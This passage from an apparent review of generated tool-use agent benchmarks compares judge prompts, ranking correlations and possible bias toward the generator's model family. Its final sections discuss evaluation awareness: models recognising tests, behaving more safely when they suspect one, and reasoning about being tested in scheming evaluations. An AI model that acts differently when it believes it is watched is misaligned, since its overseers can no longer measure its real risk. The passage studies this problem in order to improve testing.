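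Wang and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem, because they tell the judge in its prompt that the agent's interpretation "may differ but still be valid". Later in the same prompt, however, they tell it to grade completion and tool selection against the precise task, not the vague one. This matters for another pair in the rewriting prompt, where the original task is to analyze financial metrics for Apple, Google and Microsoft, and in the rewritten version the user wonders which of the three looks strongest. An agent could answer the vague question well from recent share prices without providing the metrics that the precise task requires.

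GPT-5 scored 0.677 for task fulfillment, but the published scores don't separate points lost to its mistakes from points lost to requirements it never saw. Running the same agents on both the precise and less precise versions of the requests would help separate them, though agents might also do better on the precise version simply because it tells them what to do.

The judge's marks also vary, so Wang and colleagues shuffle the grading criteria five times and average the results to reduce the effect of their order in the prompt. Human reviewers' agreement with the marks then rose from 1.24 to 1.43, where 1 means partial agreement and 2 means full agreement.

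### MCPEvol-Bench reuses the method

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, took over the two-part quality filter to test how agents cope when tools change.

| | MCP-Bench | MCPEvol-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 28 | 123 |
| Tools | 250 | 1,272 |
| Generator | o4-mini | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Minimum for solvability | 9 | 9 |
| Minimum for usefulness | 5 | 6 |
| Further checks | human inspection | attempts by agents, reviewed by a model and people |
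| Tasks | 104 | 201 |

Their generator receives two to five servers drawn at random from one category, much as ChatGPT did for ToolBench, and writes requests without tool or server names from the start. The printed example is shorter and more believable than MCP-Bench's. A user planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday wants the agent to look for morning train tickets and add them to a list in the file `work.md`. The request still gives the steps in order.

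A task takes 4.37 calls to 3.76 servers on average, or about 1.2 calls per server. Most servers are therefore called only once, and few tasks can need a long chain of calls to one server. This pattern could be realistic for small errands, but a generator would also produce it if it had to include one use of each server it was given.

Unnatural wording does less harm in Liu and colleagues' tests than in MCP-Bench, because they compare each agent's performance on the same tasks before and after changing the tools. The changes lowered GPT-5.4's task fulfilment by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Real servers change too, and the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks of monitoring. A benchmark with natural requests can therefore still be unrealistic if its tools never change.

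### Do the rankings agree?

If generated tasks ranked agents in the same order as human-written ones, their odd wording would matter less to a developer who only wants to choose a model. Yu and colleagues collected scores on older benchmarks from several sources, and six of the models also appear in MCP-Bench:

| Model | MCP-Bench (generated) | τ-bench (written by people) | WildToolBench (generated, revised by people) |
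|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.749 | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.690 | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.681 | 70.3% | 12.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.668 | 70.1% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.629 | 62.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.595 | 51.6% | 11.7% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, and −1 if the order is reversed. It is 0.66 between MCP-Bench and τ-bench, 0.09 between MCP-Bench and WildToolBench, and −0.31 between τ-bench and WildToolBench. With only six models, two unrelated tests would have a correlation of 0.66 or more about one time in eleven.

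The scoring rules may matter more than who wrote the requests. GPT-5 comes first on two of the tests and last on the third. It made an average of 79 calls per task on MCP-Bench, and needless calls accounted for 32% of its errors on WildToolBench, the highest share among the 16 models in the main error analysis. WildToolBench compares the calls with a set of accepted paths, so extra calls can fail a task. τ-bench does not penalize extra lookups, and MCP-Bench's judge scores redundancy as only one of several aspects.

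Six agents attempted both the original tasks and the new ones in τᶜ-Bench with the same tools and simulated customer, so the scores that Keren and colleagues published allow a closer comparison. The rank correlation between the agents' scores on the original and new tasks is 0.29 for airline and 0.37 for retail, where people wrote the original tasks. DeepSeek 3.1 rose from last place on the original tasks to third on the new ones in both domains. In telecom, where a program assembled the original tasks, the correlation is 0.89.

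These figures suggest that rankings on generated tasks can't simply replace rankings on human-written ones. Generation may not be the cause of the difference, since the new tasks also have longer tool sequences and more difficult customers. A direct test would have people and a model write tasks of similar difficulty for the same tools, then score the same agents on both sets in the same way.

### Does the generator's family gain?

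In the translation tests described earlier, each model came first on the test it had written and graded. Gemini 3 Flash, however, lost more than most models on τᶜ-Bench, which it had helped to write. MCP-Bench looks more like the translation tests, since OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and judged the tasks and OpenAI models took the first three places.

GPT-5 and o3 were strong models and might have taken the top two places even with an unbiased judge. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came only 12th and 15th. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came third, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, although its calls were valid and successful less often than theirs. It ranked above them because of the judge's marks, and its lead over Gemini was only 0.002, so even a slight bias could have decided the order.

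Wang and colleagues compared three judges for consistency, but all three were OpenAI models. Regrading the saved attempts with another company's model would be a fairly cheap way to check the marks for bias.

Generated tasks may also favor some agents over others. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks designed by people. When two models had both solved a task, they used more similar combinations of tools if they came from the same company. If a generator has such preferences too, its reference solutions may suit agents from its own family. A success check that accepts any way of reaching the right result would avoid this problem, but MCP-Bench's judge uses the generator's own task and dependency analysis as a reference.

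### Do agents recognise the tests?

An agent that can tell a generated task from real use may behave differently in the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of it, in 2025. Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use.

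AUROC is the usual measure of how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones. It is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts, so tests of agents seem especially easy to recognise.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

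The mix of transcripts may explain part of this. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, so a program that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUROC of 0.60. The models did much better, but they could also have used other differences in subject, such as the many short factual questions among the tests.

The assistant's writing style is a more surprising cue. Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions produced by each of the six. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions most like real use. Which model produced a session explained 11% of the variation in scores, mainly because of writing style rather than the kind of task. The judges hardly favoured their own families, giving average "test" scores of 0.498 to sessions from the same family and 0.521 to the rest.

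None of this shows whether models recognise tests by their invented names or tidy scenarios specifically. One of the questions asks whether a conversation developed through "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", which generated requests often lack, but the judges saw whole transcripts, so the assistant's replies could also have affected their answers. A researcher could change only the names in a set of requests, or only their tidiness, and measure whether models still recognised them as tests. MCP-Bench's repeated demands for evidence are another possible cue worth testing.

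### What recognition means for safety tests

Recognition matters most when a test measures what an agent chooses to do. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in 10% of cases when it treats the situation as real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 70% of the tests,

measured rate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

The test would then understate the real risk by more than half. Tests with simulated tools, such as ToolEmu, could also overstate the risk, because an agent may behave worse if it realises that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

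There is evidence that models notice when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test. According to Li and colleagues, it reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming. They also describe experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. Awareness can therefore affect test results, though being able to identify a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted during a task.

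One response is to build tests from real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions and has a judge compare each result with another real transcript. It measures realism by how often the judge mistakes the continuation for the real transcript. The comparison set has 20 harmless sessions and 10 with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal which transcript is the test. The judge also rates the original sessions the same way, which shows how much realism the continuation loses.

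The same comparison would work for multi-tool requests. A judge could be shown one generated request and one logged request for similar tools. If the judge picked the real one only half the time, it couldn't tell them apart. The continuation audits also scan for agents that mention being tested, but silence is weak evidence that an agent hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models without a reasoning mode mentioned being tested in under 1% of cases, even though their behaviour gave no clear sign that they were unaware of it.
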